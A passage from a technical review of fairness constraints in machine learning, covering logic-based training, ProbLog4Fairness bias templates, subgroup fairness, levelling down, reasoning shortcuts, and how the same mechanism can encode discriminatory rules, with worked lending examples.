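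That layer also changes scores more in smaller groups. Suppose a batch contains 80 people from A and 20 from B, and A's average raw score is higher by 1. The smallest total change, as the layer measures it, lowers everyone in A by 0.2 and raises everyone in B by 0.8. If B's average were higher by 1 instead, everyone in B would lose 0.8.

### Rules about direction and exact rates

Monotonicity constraints are easier to guarantee. Wang and Gupta used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and prevented chosen curves from sloping the wrong way. The trained model cannot violate the constraints for anyone, including people unlike those in the training data.

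One of Wang and Gupta's tests used records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. An unconstrained model rated people who were five or six months behind on their bills as less likely to default than people who were two or three months behind. The model had learned this from little evidence, since only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind. In a model with two features, a constraint removed the fault, and accuracy went from 81.55% to 81.60%. In a model with 24 features and six constraints, accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, or about 70 more mistakes among the 6,000 people in the test data. They attribute the drop to chance because accuracy on the training data hardly changed, but they report only one split of the data, which is not enough to be sure.

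In the law school test, accuracy was about 95% with or without constraints. This is weak evidence that the constraints don't reduce accuracy, because about 95% of the students passed the bar exam and a model could score as well by predicting that everyone passed.

To test a constraint that favours disadvantaged people, Wang and Gupta used data about more than 600,000 requests for school funding and required that a poorer school never score lower than a richer one with an otherwise identical request. When the model used all 28 features, the largest gap in favour of richer schools fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, and the model ranked requests as well as before. But the original gap was under one point, so the test shows little about how the method would handle a large one. They also caution that engineers must find and constrain every relevant feature, and that the method does not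 suit inputs without a natural order, such as addresses or photographs.

Engineers can enforce parity by requiring exact equality instead of penalising a gap. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the method of multipliers to do this. The multiplier for an equality constraint can be positive or negative, so the same term can push a group's approval rate up or down until it matches the rate for the whole population.

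Their training program also comes closer to counting actual decisions, because it passes each score through a steep S-shaped curve that turns scores well above 0.5 into nearly 1 and scores well below 0.5 into nearly 0. Groups with equal average scores but different approval rates are then less likely to count as equal.

This was tested on ten random splits of the COMPAS data. Exact equality and a tolerance of 0.0001 gave the smallest gaps between groups, while a tolerance of 0.01 left visibly larger gaps. The main advantage of exact equality is therefore that nobody has to choose a tolerance.

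Barthakur and Chamon can also set the rate of positive predictions, which parity does not specify. When they set it at 50% in every group, accuracy on the test data was the same as with parity alone. At 10% or 90%, the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

### Banned words in a language model

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Semantic loss treats outputs as independent, so it does not apply directly, and adding up the probabilities of every permitted text would take far too long.

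Kareem Ahmed, Kai-Wei Chang and Guy Van den Broeck (2023) found a way around this in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*. Their training program samples a text from the model and uses only texts close to it. It finds the probability of every word at each position while keeping the other words fixed, then computes the semantic loss as if the positions were independent. Suppose the rule bans a list of words, and banned words have a total probability of 0.02 at one position, 0.05 at another and zero elsewhere. The rule then holds with probability 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93, and the loss is about 0.07.

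They applied this to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a rule that banned a list of toxic words. The model produced less toxic text than it did with earlier methods. As with other soft constraints, training made the banned words less likely but did not rule them out. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024), by the same three researchers, removes this limitation. It applies the rule while the model generates text and guarantees that the output satisfies it.

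Even with that guarantee, the rule covers only the words on the list, and a sentence can insult a group without using any of them. A rule that a model should describe two groups with equal respect would need a predicate for "respect". That predicate would probably have to come from another learned model and would carry any bias that model had. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez leave applying their method to large language models to future research.

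### Old data and unreliable labels

Much of the evidence for fairness constraints comes from a few old datasets. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, the German credit records from the 1970s, and the law school data from the 1990s. Adult contains only incomes, not decisions. Heilmann and colleagues plan to test their method on newer census data and suggest a practical case study. None of the LTN experiments shows what happens to applicants when a bank or employer uses such a model.

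The labels are a more basic problem. The COMPAS label records whether the police arrested someone again within two years, not whether the person committed another crime. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. Measures that compare error rates then count some wrong predictions as right. Parity and counterfactual fairness avoid this because they compare predictions with each other rather than with the labels, but the accuracy figures reported with them still depend on the labels.

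Those figures can make a good correction look harmful. Suppose 100 applicants from Mary's neighbourhood are creditworthy, but the bank refused ten of them because of prejudice. A model that approves all 100 is right every time, but its accuracy measured against the bank's records is 90%, while a model that copies the ten refusals gets 100%. If a fairness rule turns the second model into the first, the researchers will report that accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

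Conversely, a rule may equalise approval rates by approving the wrong people from the disadvantaged group, and inaccurate labels may hide this. Kestel and Kern cite an argument by Akintande and colleagues (2025) that methods applied during or after training are vulnerable to systematic errors in the labels. Unlike Ceccon and colleagues, who tested on undamaged labels, Greco and colleagues and Heilmann and colleagues trained and tested on labels from the same source. Their rules specify how predictions for different groups should compare, but not which labels are wrong.

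## Describing the source of bias as a logic program

Engineers can write rules for how bias got into the data instead of constraining a model's predictions. In ProbLog4Fairness, Adriaensen and colleagues' version of this approach, the rules describe how an unrecorded fair answer turned into the recorded one. Training uses these rules and the recorded answers to teach a network to predict the fair answers, without needing a formula for fairness.

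This means training a network to predict something that is missing from its data. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) did this with handwritten digits in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. They labelled pairs of images only with the sum of the two digits, and used a rule for addition to connect the network's prediction for each digit to that sum. The network learned to recognise single digits without labels for them. After training on 3,000 pairs, it got 92% of new sums right, compared with 78% for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. In ProbLog4Fairness, the fair label corresponds to the unlabelled digits and the recorded label to the sum.

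### A program for a prejudiced lender

ProbLog is a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues built on top of it, lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. One of Adriaensen and colleagues' examples, slightly simplified, is a program for a lender that is prejudiced against people from poor neighbourhoods:

h(x) :: CanRepay(x)

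0.21 :: Prejudice(x) ← PoorNeighbourhood(x)

GetsLoan(x) ← CanRepay(x) ∧ ¬Prejudice(x)

The number before "::" is a probability, and the arrow means "if". In the first line, the network's output h(x) is the probability that the applicant can repay. In the second line, each applicant from a poor neighbourhood has a 21% chance of facing prejudice. In the third line, applicants get a loan if they can repay and face no prejudice.

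For an applicant from a poor neighbourhood, the probability of a loan is therefore P = 0.79h. Training compares P, not h, with the bank's recorded decision, and adjusts each weight w in the network by the chain rule:

dL/dw = dL/dP × dP/dh × dh/dw

where L is the loss. The program supplies the middle term, which is 0.79 for poor neighbourhoods and 1 elsewhere.

As a result, a refusal lowers the applicant's score less if prejudice could explain it. Suppose the network gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of being able to repay, but the bank refused the loan. In ordinary training the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. With the program, the probability of a refusal is 1 − 0.79 × 0.9 = 0.289, so the loss is 1.24, and the gradient towards a lower score is about a quarter as strong.

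If the bank approved 40% of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods, the loss is lowest when 0.79h averages 0.40. The network then learns that about 51% of them (0.40/0.79) can repay. The original program also has a rule for random recording mistakes. If 5% of the records were wrong in either direction, the estimate would be 49%.

After training, the bank drops the rule about prejudice and uses h alone, because keeping the rule would reproduce the prejudice. If the bank approved 60% of other applicants and judged them correctly, a gap of about nine percentage points remains. Statistical parity would remove that gap, but ProbLog4Fairness treats it as a real difference in ability to repay.

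Out of 100 applicants from poor neighbourhoods, the bank refused 60, of whom about 11 could have repaid. The network cannot identify those 11, so it can only raise the scores of everyone with similar records. If neighbourhood is one of its inputs and the cut-off is 0.5, the corrected model approves any type of applicant from a poor neighbourhood whom the bank used to approve at least 39.5% of the time, rather than at least 50%.

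### Templates for three kinds of bias

Adriaensen and colleagues provide templates for label, measurement and historical bias. The label bias template has four probabilities, two for each of two groups. One is the chance that a favourable label becomes unfavourable, and the other is the chance of the reverse. The loan program uses one of the four and sets the other three to zero.

For measurement bias, the rules run in the other direction, from the recorded feature to the true one. Suppose a woman's record shows unstable employment, but there is a 30% chance that it does so only because she took maternity leave. If the network gives a score of 0.4 to applicants with unstable jobs and 0.8 to otherwise identical applicants with stable ones, her score is

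0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

The bank has to keep this step when it uses the model, unless it starts collecting the correct feature. With four yes-or-no features that might be wrong, the program averages over 16 possible versions of each person.

Historical bias affects both people's incomes and repayment, so the template for it can combine corrections to the features and the labels. A simpler method works if the link between income and repayment would be the same in a world without discrimination. The engineer trains an ordinary network on the real data and, when the bank uses it, applies the measurement template to estimate what each person's income would have been in that world.

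An applicant with a low income gets the score of someone with a higher income, although the applicant's chance of default has not changed, so the score is not a forecast of what the applicant will do. Adriaensen and colleagues present this as a way to give people more opportunities despite past discrimination. The bank would have to accept more defaults, and the program provides no basis for deciding whether it should.

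### Tests on artificial data

Adriaensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial datasets of 10,000 people, with a yes-or-no income feature and three related features. They added a known amount of bias, trained networks on the biased data and tested them against the unbiased labels. When they gave the program the correct probabilities, its accuracy and statistical disparity were close to those of a network trained on unbiased data.

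The researchers compared ProbLog4Fairness with three other methods. One deletes the protected attribute, another, called massaging, changes some of the training labels to make the groups' approval rates more equal, and the third adjusts a finished network's predictions to reach statistical parity. These methods generally reduced the disparity but made less accurate predictions. When the researchers gave the groups a real difference in outcomes as well as one caused by bias, ProbLog4Fairness removed only the part caused by bias, while the others reduced the whole difference towards zero.

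The comparison favoured ProbLog4Fairness, because no other method received the true size of the bias. It also included no method like the one in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), which had already corrected training for labelling errors that are more common in one group, without using logic. The tests therefore show that the correction works when the description of the bias is right, but not that logic is necessary for it. The advantage of the logic program is that engineers can combine several sources of bias and revise the rules without working out a new formula each time.

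The researchers also generated the data from the same kinds of bias that their templates describe. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) warns that such tests can make a method look better than it is, because real prejudice is messier.

### Student grades with real prejudice

Lenders created a dataset to avoid this problem. It contains 856 records of school students, half of them girls. Each record is labelled with whether the student passed an exam and whether a volunteer expected them to pass. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, treat the exam results as fair because every student had a chance to take the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how well they would have done the job.

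The volunteers saw short profiles of eight students at a time, predicted their grades and ranked them. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, such as examples of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. In the labels based on the rankings, 30% of the boys who had passed the exam were marked as failing, compared with 15% of the girls.

On these data, ProbLog4Fairness predicted the exam results better than the other correction methods did, though not as well as a network trained on the exam results themselves. The other methods wrongly appeared to be better when tested against the volunteers' labels. Lenders found a similar reversal. Massaging made the pass rates of boys and girls more equal, but it predicted the exam results less accurately than a network with no correction. She calls this "window dressing", because the boys it moved up were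 not always the ones who deserved to pass.

Adriaensen and colleagues estimated the program's probabilities by comparing the volunteers' labels with the exam results. Two simpler programs did better than the full one, even though each relied on a false assumption. The first was that no failing student had been marked as passing, and the second was that the volunteers had made no mistakes about girls. The researchers suggest that the full program did worse because its estimates were unreliable, since only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam.

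The program also gives every boy the same chance of an unfair label, but in Lenders's figures the volunteers' mistakes depended heavily on how much a student studied. The table shows how many students in each group had passed the exam but were marked as failing.

| | Studied less than two hours | Studied longer |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 66 of 184 (36%) | 39 of 244 (16%) |
| Girls | 28 of 88 (32%) | 26 of 340 (8%) |

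Among students who studied little, girls fared almost as badly as boys. Much of the difference between the sexes arose because more boys studied little. A correction based only on sex gives too much help to boys who studied longer and too little to girls who studied little. An engineer could add a rule about study time, but would have to know that it mattered.

### Correcting for several attributes at once

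Adriaensen and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "mouth slightly open". In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked a sample of these labels. About 21% of the faces labelled as having a closed mouth had an open one, while 1.6% of the "open" labels were wrong. They then produced corrected labels for this attribute.

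The errors were related to three other labels: smiling, blurry and high cheekbones. Adriaensen and colleagues wrote a biasing rule for each label and a program that applied all three rules in sequence. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a network finds most of the open mouths and raises few false alarms.

| Training | F1 score on the corrected labels |
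|---|---|
| Original labels, no correction | 0.86 |
| Correction for one attribute | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Correction for all three | 0.92 |
| Corrected labels | 0.95 |

Correcting for all three also brought the disparities closer to their true levels than correcting for one did. In lending, a program that describes only prejudice against a neighbourhood could likewise leave prejudice against women or older people uncorrected.

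None of the three attributes is protected, so this is a test of repairing labels rather than of reducing discrimination. One of them, high cheekbones, is also hard to define. Wu and colleagues found that two people who independently labelled 1,000 of the faces disagreed about it in 512 cases, roughly what guessing would produce.

### When the assumed size of the bias is wrong

In all these tests, the researchers knew or could measure how much bias there was, but usually nobody knows. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) points out that the source and extent of the bias are unclear in the datasets that most fairness research uses, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. It also finds that how well a correction works depends on the type of bias, so choosing the wrong template could matter as much as choosing the wrong number.

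To test the effect of a wrong number, Adriaensen and colleagues fixed the true probability of bias at 0.3 and varied the one in the program from 0 to 1. Accuracy was highest when the two matched, and small errors did little harm. The loan example shows why larger errors are more serious. The bank's records show that it approved 40% of the group in every row of this table:

| Assumed share of creditworthy people refused through prejudice | Share of the group that the network learns can repay |
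|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 11% | 45% |
| 21% | 51% |
| 31% | 58% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 100% |

If the true figure is 21%, an engineer who assumes 0% leaves all the prejudice in the model. An engineer who assumes 50% leads the bank to expect repayment from 80% of the group when only 51% can repay. This harms both the bank and the borrowers who default.

*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) uses statistics rather than a logic program to recover the decisions people deserved. It too finds that moderate mistakes are tolerable. The method's error grows roughly in proportion to how far reality departs from the assumptions about unfairness. The size of that departure is "typically unknown in practice", so the paper proposes repeating the analysis with a range of values.

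### Why the records do not reveal the number

Training can't determine the probability of prejudice along with the network's weights, because every row of the table fits the bank's records equally well. Few creditworthy applicants and no prejudice produce the same 40% as many creditworthy applicants and a lot of prejudice. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore rule out learning the two together, since training could settle on a biased classifier.

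They cite *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022), which studies records that confirm only some of the true cases. For example, people without health insurance see doctors less often, so fewer of those who are ill have a diagnosis. Gerych and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, infinitely many combinations of illness rates and diagnosis rates explain the same records, including one in which doctors diagnose everyone who is ill.

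Extra assumptions can produce a single solution. Gerych and colleagues consider assuming that the features determine the true answer with certainty. This is reasonable for pictures, and it helps explain why Manhaeve and colleagues could learn an error rate jointly. When they replaced 20% of the sums in their digit experiment with random numbers, their program estimated the share at 21%. But the assumption fails for lending, because two loan applicants with identical records can differ in whether they repay.

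A bank could instead assume that applicants with the same record are equally creditworthy in both groups, and that it has always judged group A correctly. The difference in approval rates between matching applicants would then give the probability of prejudice. However, this assumes that prejudice causes the entire difference, which is what the bank wanted to find out.

### Using a small set of fair labels

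A more reliable solution is to find the fair label for some of the people in the data. Adriaensen and colleagues use a standard inequality to work out how many are needed. To estimate a probability to within an error ε, with confidence γ, requires

n ≥ ln(2/(1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, n is about 184, and all of these people must belong to the disadvantaged group and have a favourable fair label. If about half the group can repay, the bank would need to examine more than 360 of its members. Even then, if the estimate is 21%, the true value could be anywhere from 11% to 31%, which means that between 45% and 58% of the group can repay. Halving the error takes four times as many people.

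Checking the result also requires fair labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged image labels and measured how much worse a model did for one group. As they increased the damage from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the damaged labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones.

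Lenders suggests that a bank could use repayment records as its fair labels. These show which borrowers should not have received loans, but not how often the bank refused people who would have repaid. The bank could estimate that by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. No such experiment is possible for historical bias, because nobody can observe what applicants would have earned in a world without discrimination.

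## Constraints that are satisfied while unfairness remains

A fairness constraint restricts only what its formula mentions. Even when the labels are accurate, a model can satisfy the constraint exactly and still treat people unfairly in ways the formula doesn't cover. This can happen by accident or because a lender or employer exploits the omission.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

Suppose a bank must approve men and women at the same rate, and must also approve groups A and B, here two races, at the same rate. It makes these decisions:

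| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 100 approved | 50 of 80 approved | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Women | 50 of 80 approved | 0 of 20 approved | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 90 of 180 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 280 (50%) |

Both rules hold exactly, yet the bank refuses every woman from group B. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, propose applying the rule to a large collection of subgroups as well. For statistical parity, every subgroup g must satisfy

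P(g) × | P(approve) − P(approve | g) | ≤ γ

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of all applicants and γ is the largest violation allowed. Women from group B are 20 of the 280 applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so the left side is 0.036. Because the formula multiplies by the size of the subgroup, it offers little protection to small ones. With γ at 0.01, the bank could refuse everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants.

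Checking many subgroups is also difficult. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations, and Kearns and colleagues prove that no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated subgroup in every case. They search for it with ordinary learning methods, which work well in practice but can miss it. During training, two programs alternate. One looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the other adds a penalty for that violation and adjusts the classifier.

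They tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and defining subgroups by 18 attributes, mostly about race. The classifier was wrong 12% of the time when γ was about 0.025, and 21% of the time when the search could find no unfairness. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time, so removing the last of the detectable unfairness halved the classifier's advantage over that guess. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) found smaller losses of accuracy on four datasets. It also found that equalising false positive rates for one attribute at a time left substantial unfairness between subgroups, so the problem occurs in real data as well as in invented tables.

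*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) examines government data in which people in the "Africa" category seemed to be treated fairly when the analysis used that attribute alone, but had the highest average error when it combined attributes. *MIFair* (2026) describes a training method that reduces gaps between such combinations. It counts any gap of up to 0.2 as acceptable, so a bank that approves 60% of applicants from one subgroup and 40% from another would just pass.

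Some of the harm to subgroups may be noise, however. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) examined corrections that narrowed a gap by race or by sex in US census data. In 69.9% of cases, the correction also widened the gap between combinations of race and sex or lowered accuracy for the worst-served combination. But the same thing happened in 55.0% of cases when Tomar retrained an uncorrected model with a different random seed and data sample. An audit that reported only the first figure would greatly overstate the harm the corrections caused.

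No rule can protect every possible group of people, because the people a model gets wrong also form a group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that correcting only for gender may disadvantage men who care for relatives or children, and a rule about gender would not reveal this.

### Approving the wrong people on purpose

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes a "catalog of evils", a list of discriminatory practices that a definition of fairness should prevent. In one of them, the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a company deliberately picks unsuitable members of a group to give the whole group a bad record.

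The bank in the earlier example has 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. It satisfies statistical parity if it approves 50 people from A who will repay and 50 from B who will default. A year later, every borrower from A has repaid and every borrower from B has defaulted, which looks like a good reason to stop lending to B. The 40 people in B who would have repaid never received loans, so the bank has no repayment data on them.

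Equalized odds would forbid this, because the true positive rate is 0.83 in A and zero in B. But an auditor who has only the repayment records can't calculate those rates. Choosing at random in B, as in the earlier example, has a similar but milder effect. Dwork and colleagues mention a similar practice in hiring, where some firms apparently interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

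The list also includes *reverse tokenism*. The bank refuses one excellent applicant from A. Whenever someone from B complains about being refused, the bank points to the applicant from A as proof that group membership had nothing to do with it.

Dwork and colleagues respond with a version of individual fairness in which two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them. If a safe applicant from A has a 95% chance of a loan, a safe applicant from B at a distance of 0.05 must have at least a 90% chance. The bank can then no longer refuse the creditworthy people in B while approving their counterparts in A, or single out one excellent applicant for refusal.

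Finding a suitable measure of distance is still difficult. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that the measure should be public.

Individual fairness also permits some discrimination against whole groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 potential customers, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and 90 people in each group have low credit scores. The lender shows everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to drive them away. People with equal scores get equal treatment, so individual fairness is satisfied, but the lender drives away 90% of group B and only 10% of group A. To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring statistical parity and applying individual fairness strictly only within each group. The lender may then treat equally risky people from different groups differently, so definitions of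 fairness conflict here, as they did earlier.

### Equality by making people worse off

A bank that reaches statistical parity by lowering group A's approvals from 60 to 40 helps nobody in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this *levelling down*.

They give the example of a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Engineers can make the system flag more Black patients, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary check-ups. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the engineers can still close it by making the system miss more cancers in white patients.

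Training tends to produce this kind of solution because it searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing a borderline prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to change borderline cases in both groups, up in one and down in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, which hides the losses.

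Lowering one group's rate is easier to defend when resources are scarce. If a bank can fund only 100 loans, an extra loan to someone in group B means one fewer for group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage may be justified in such cases, but missing a white patient's cancer does not help a Black patient.

The size of the loss varies. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds that existing methods substantially help the disadvantaged group but greatly lower the advantaged group's rate of favourable decisions in 31% to 63% of tasks, depending on the method. One method lowered that rate only from 0.489 to 0.462 on average. In a more extreme case, Tomar found that setting a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Few auditors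 would recommend these models, though, because only 1.7% of those that narrowed a gap stayed within one point of the original model's accuracy.

Levelling down has also appeared in Meta's ad delivery system. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in housing advertisements and agreed to bring the mix of people who see each advertisement closer to the mix eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with Meta's correction on for one advertisement in each pair. The correction reduced racial imbalance to within the 10% threshold in all 18 pairs used to measure it, but across all 36 pairs it cut the number of people reached by an average of 9.8%. In four of six tests of a hair product advertisement, both groups being compared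 saw less of it. The campaigns had budgets of only $20, and the two versions ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference.

The settlement also counts how many times people see an advertisement, not how many people see it. As Imana and colleagues point out, showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups instead, and this reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a fairness constraint reduced the benefit to men without helping women. This was prevented by requiring the platform to show as many advertisements as before.

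Mittelstadt and colleagues' general remedy is a *minimum rate constraint*:

P(approve | A) ≥ m and P(approve | B) ≥ m

Lowering group A's rate does not help satisfy this constraint. If the bank can predict repayment perfectly and m is 0.5, it approves 60 people from A and 50 from B, including ten in B who will default, and a gap of ten points remains. Setting m at 0.6 closes the gap, but then 20 of B's borrowers will default. In tests on the Adult data, the constraint raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the men's level without lowering the men's. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a given level of equality this way typically reduces accuracy more than an ordinary parity rule does.

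People also have to decide which rate the minimum applies to. A bank could meet a minimum approval rate by lending to people who will default, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. A minimum true positive rate avoids this if the labels are accurate. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, gives the example of requiring a medical image classifier to find at least 70% of true cases in every group.

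### Concepts with the wrong meaning

A neurosymbolic model can also satisfy a formula by giving one of its predicates the wrong meaning, an error called a *reasoning shortcut*. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system with a rule to stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the system learns to classify pedestrians as red lights, it still stops every time. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to drive through red lights.

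In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) define a model as taking a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its concepts differ from the true ones. Suppose the training data contain only two pairs of handwritten digits, 0 and 6 (labelled with their sum, 6) and 2 and 8 (labelled 10). A network that reads the first pair as 3 and 3 and the second as 5 and 5 gets both sums right but misreads all four digits.

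The same could happen with a rule that the bank approves every low-risk applicant. If past decisions depended on neighbourhood and nobody labels the applicants' actual risk, the network can learn that LowRisk means "lives in a rich neighbourhood". Its decisions then match the records and fully satisfy the rule, but creditworthy people in poor neighbourhoods still don't get loans. Estimating prejudice from lending records poses a similar problem, because several explanations fit the same data.

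Labelled examples of each concept are the main remedy. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network turns each input into a list of numbers. For each concept, it averages the lists from the labelled examples to form a *prototype*. It classifies new inputs by how close they are to each prototype, so training has to fit the examples as well as the rule. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for recognising concepts rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on a digit task and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a shape task.

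One example is enough there because different pictures of a 3 look alike. But creditworthy people may have little in common, and a bank often can't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. If all the bank's examples came from group A, the prototype for "creditworthy" might also describe a typical applicant from A. Another option is to have a pretrained model label the concepts, but Marra and colleagues warn that the new model may then inherit the pretrained model's misunderstandings.

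### New applicants and new places

Whether a model satisfies a rule about rates depends on the population it is applied to. Suppose a bank's model approves exactly the applicants with a strong credit record, and half the applicants in each group have one in the city where the model was trained. Both approval rates are 50%. If the bank opens a branch in a city where 60% of group A and 30% of group B have strong records, the same model produces a 30-point gap. If the model satisfies a rule for every possible input, such as a ban on changing the decision when only the recorded sex changes, it will also satisfy that rule in the new city.

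A constraint that holds on the training data can fail on new people, even in the same city. A large network may memorise its training data and so satisfy equalized odds on it, even if its errors on everyone else are very unequal. Zietlow and colleagues (2022), cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, reviewed fairness methods for image recognition and found that none used separate data to measure the error rates it was meant to equalise. Most of the methods narrowed the gap between groups by finding fewer true cases in every group.

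*Generalisation bounds*, such as Chamon and Ribeiro's, limit how far a rule satisfied in training can fail on new cases. Kearns and colleagues have a version for subgroups. Estimating the rates for all combinations of d yes-or-no attributes to within an error ε takes an amount of data proportional to d/ε². Going from 10 attributes to 20 therefore doubles the data needed, although the number of combinations rises from about a thousand to about a million. These bounds apply only if new applicants come from the same population as the training data, so they don't cover the second city, where the bank would have to measure its approval rates again.

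Training can also change the cases on which a correction has to work. Developers often train language models with a scoring model, which may favour irrelevant features such as length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers during training. A small language model wrote shorter answers as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to tell which of these had happened.

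Length is not a protected attribute, so this is only indirect evidence about discrimination. But a lender that penalises its model for using postcodes could face a similar problem if the model starts to rely on another proxy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a model's answers after the correction and measuring several features besides the one the developers meant to fix.

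## Why the same mechanism can encode discrimination

Methods that train a model on logical constraints can enforce a *corrective rule*, written to reduce a group's unjustified disadvantage, and can usually also enforce a *discriminatory rule*, which imposes such a disadvantage. They train the model towards satisfying any formula their language can express. To express most definitions of fairness, that language needs terms for groups or for features that stand in for them, and someone can use the same terms to write a discriminatory rule. The training program treats the formula only as a calculation on numbers, and no step checks how it would affect people.

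### One symbol in the loan rule

These two rules differ by a single symbol:

∀x ( B(x) → Approve(x) )

∀x ( B(x) → ¬Approve(x) )

The bank approves everyone in group B under the first rule and no one under the second. In the running example, the bank approves 40 of the 100 applicants from B. If the satisfaction level is a plain average over group B, it starts at 0.6 for the second rule, because the bank already refuses 60 people. Each further refusal adds 0.01.

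Training would raise the discriminatory rule's satisfaction level just as it would raise a parity rule's. Suppose the average score is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, which has 100 applicants, and the parity rule's level is 1 minus the difference between the averages, or 0.8. Raising one B applicant's score by 0.1 raises the parity rule's level by 0.001 and lowers the discriminatory rule's level by the same amount. The two rules therefore give equally strong training signals for that applicant, in opposite directions.

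The discriminatory rule is easier to guarantee than parity, because a hard layer can reject each applicant from B individually but can't enforce parity one applicant at a time.

Monotonicity constraints are just as easy to reverse. Under Wang and Gupta's rule, a disadvantaged person never scores lower than an advantaged person with the same record. An engineer could reverse the rule so that the disadvantaged person never scores higher, and it would hold just as reliably for new applicants.

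### A new rule about zebras

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used a harmless example to show how quickly a user can change a trained network with a new rule. They started with GoogLeNet, a network that names the objects in photographs. To create a predicate for "striped", they collected 150 photographs of stripes and 150 without them, then trained a *linear probe*, a small classifier that used GoogLeNet's internal activations to tell the two sets apart. They made predicates for other concepts, including the horse family, in the same way.

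Across 3,000 photographs, the statement that every striped member of the horse family is a zebra was true to degree 0.98. The network also classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez then added a rule that striped members of the horse family are not zebras unless they are black and white:

∀x ( Equid(x) ∧ Stripe(x) ∧ ¬BlackWhite(x) → ¬Zebra(x) )

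The rule's satisfaction level rose from 0.09 before training to 0.94 after five iterations, when the network's score for the quagga as a zebra was only 0.08.

Biologists class the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's original answer was defensible. Training replaced it because the user had chosen a different one. The retrained network still classified the quagga as a striped member of the horse family, to degree 0.97, but its colour now excluded it from the zebra class. A lending model could similarly still rate an applicant as low-risk but refuse the loan because of the applicant's group.

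This was one rule in one network, so other rules may take longer to train. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez present the user's control as a way to align AI with human values. They leave some of those values, including "non-maleficence", to future work.

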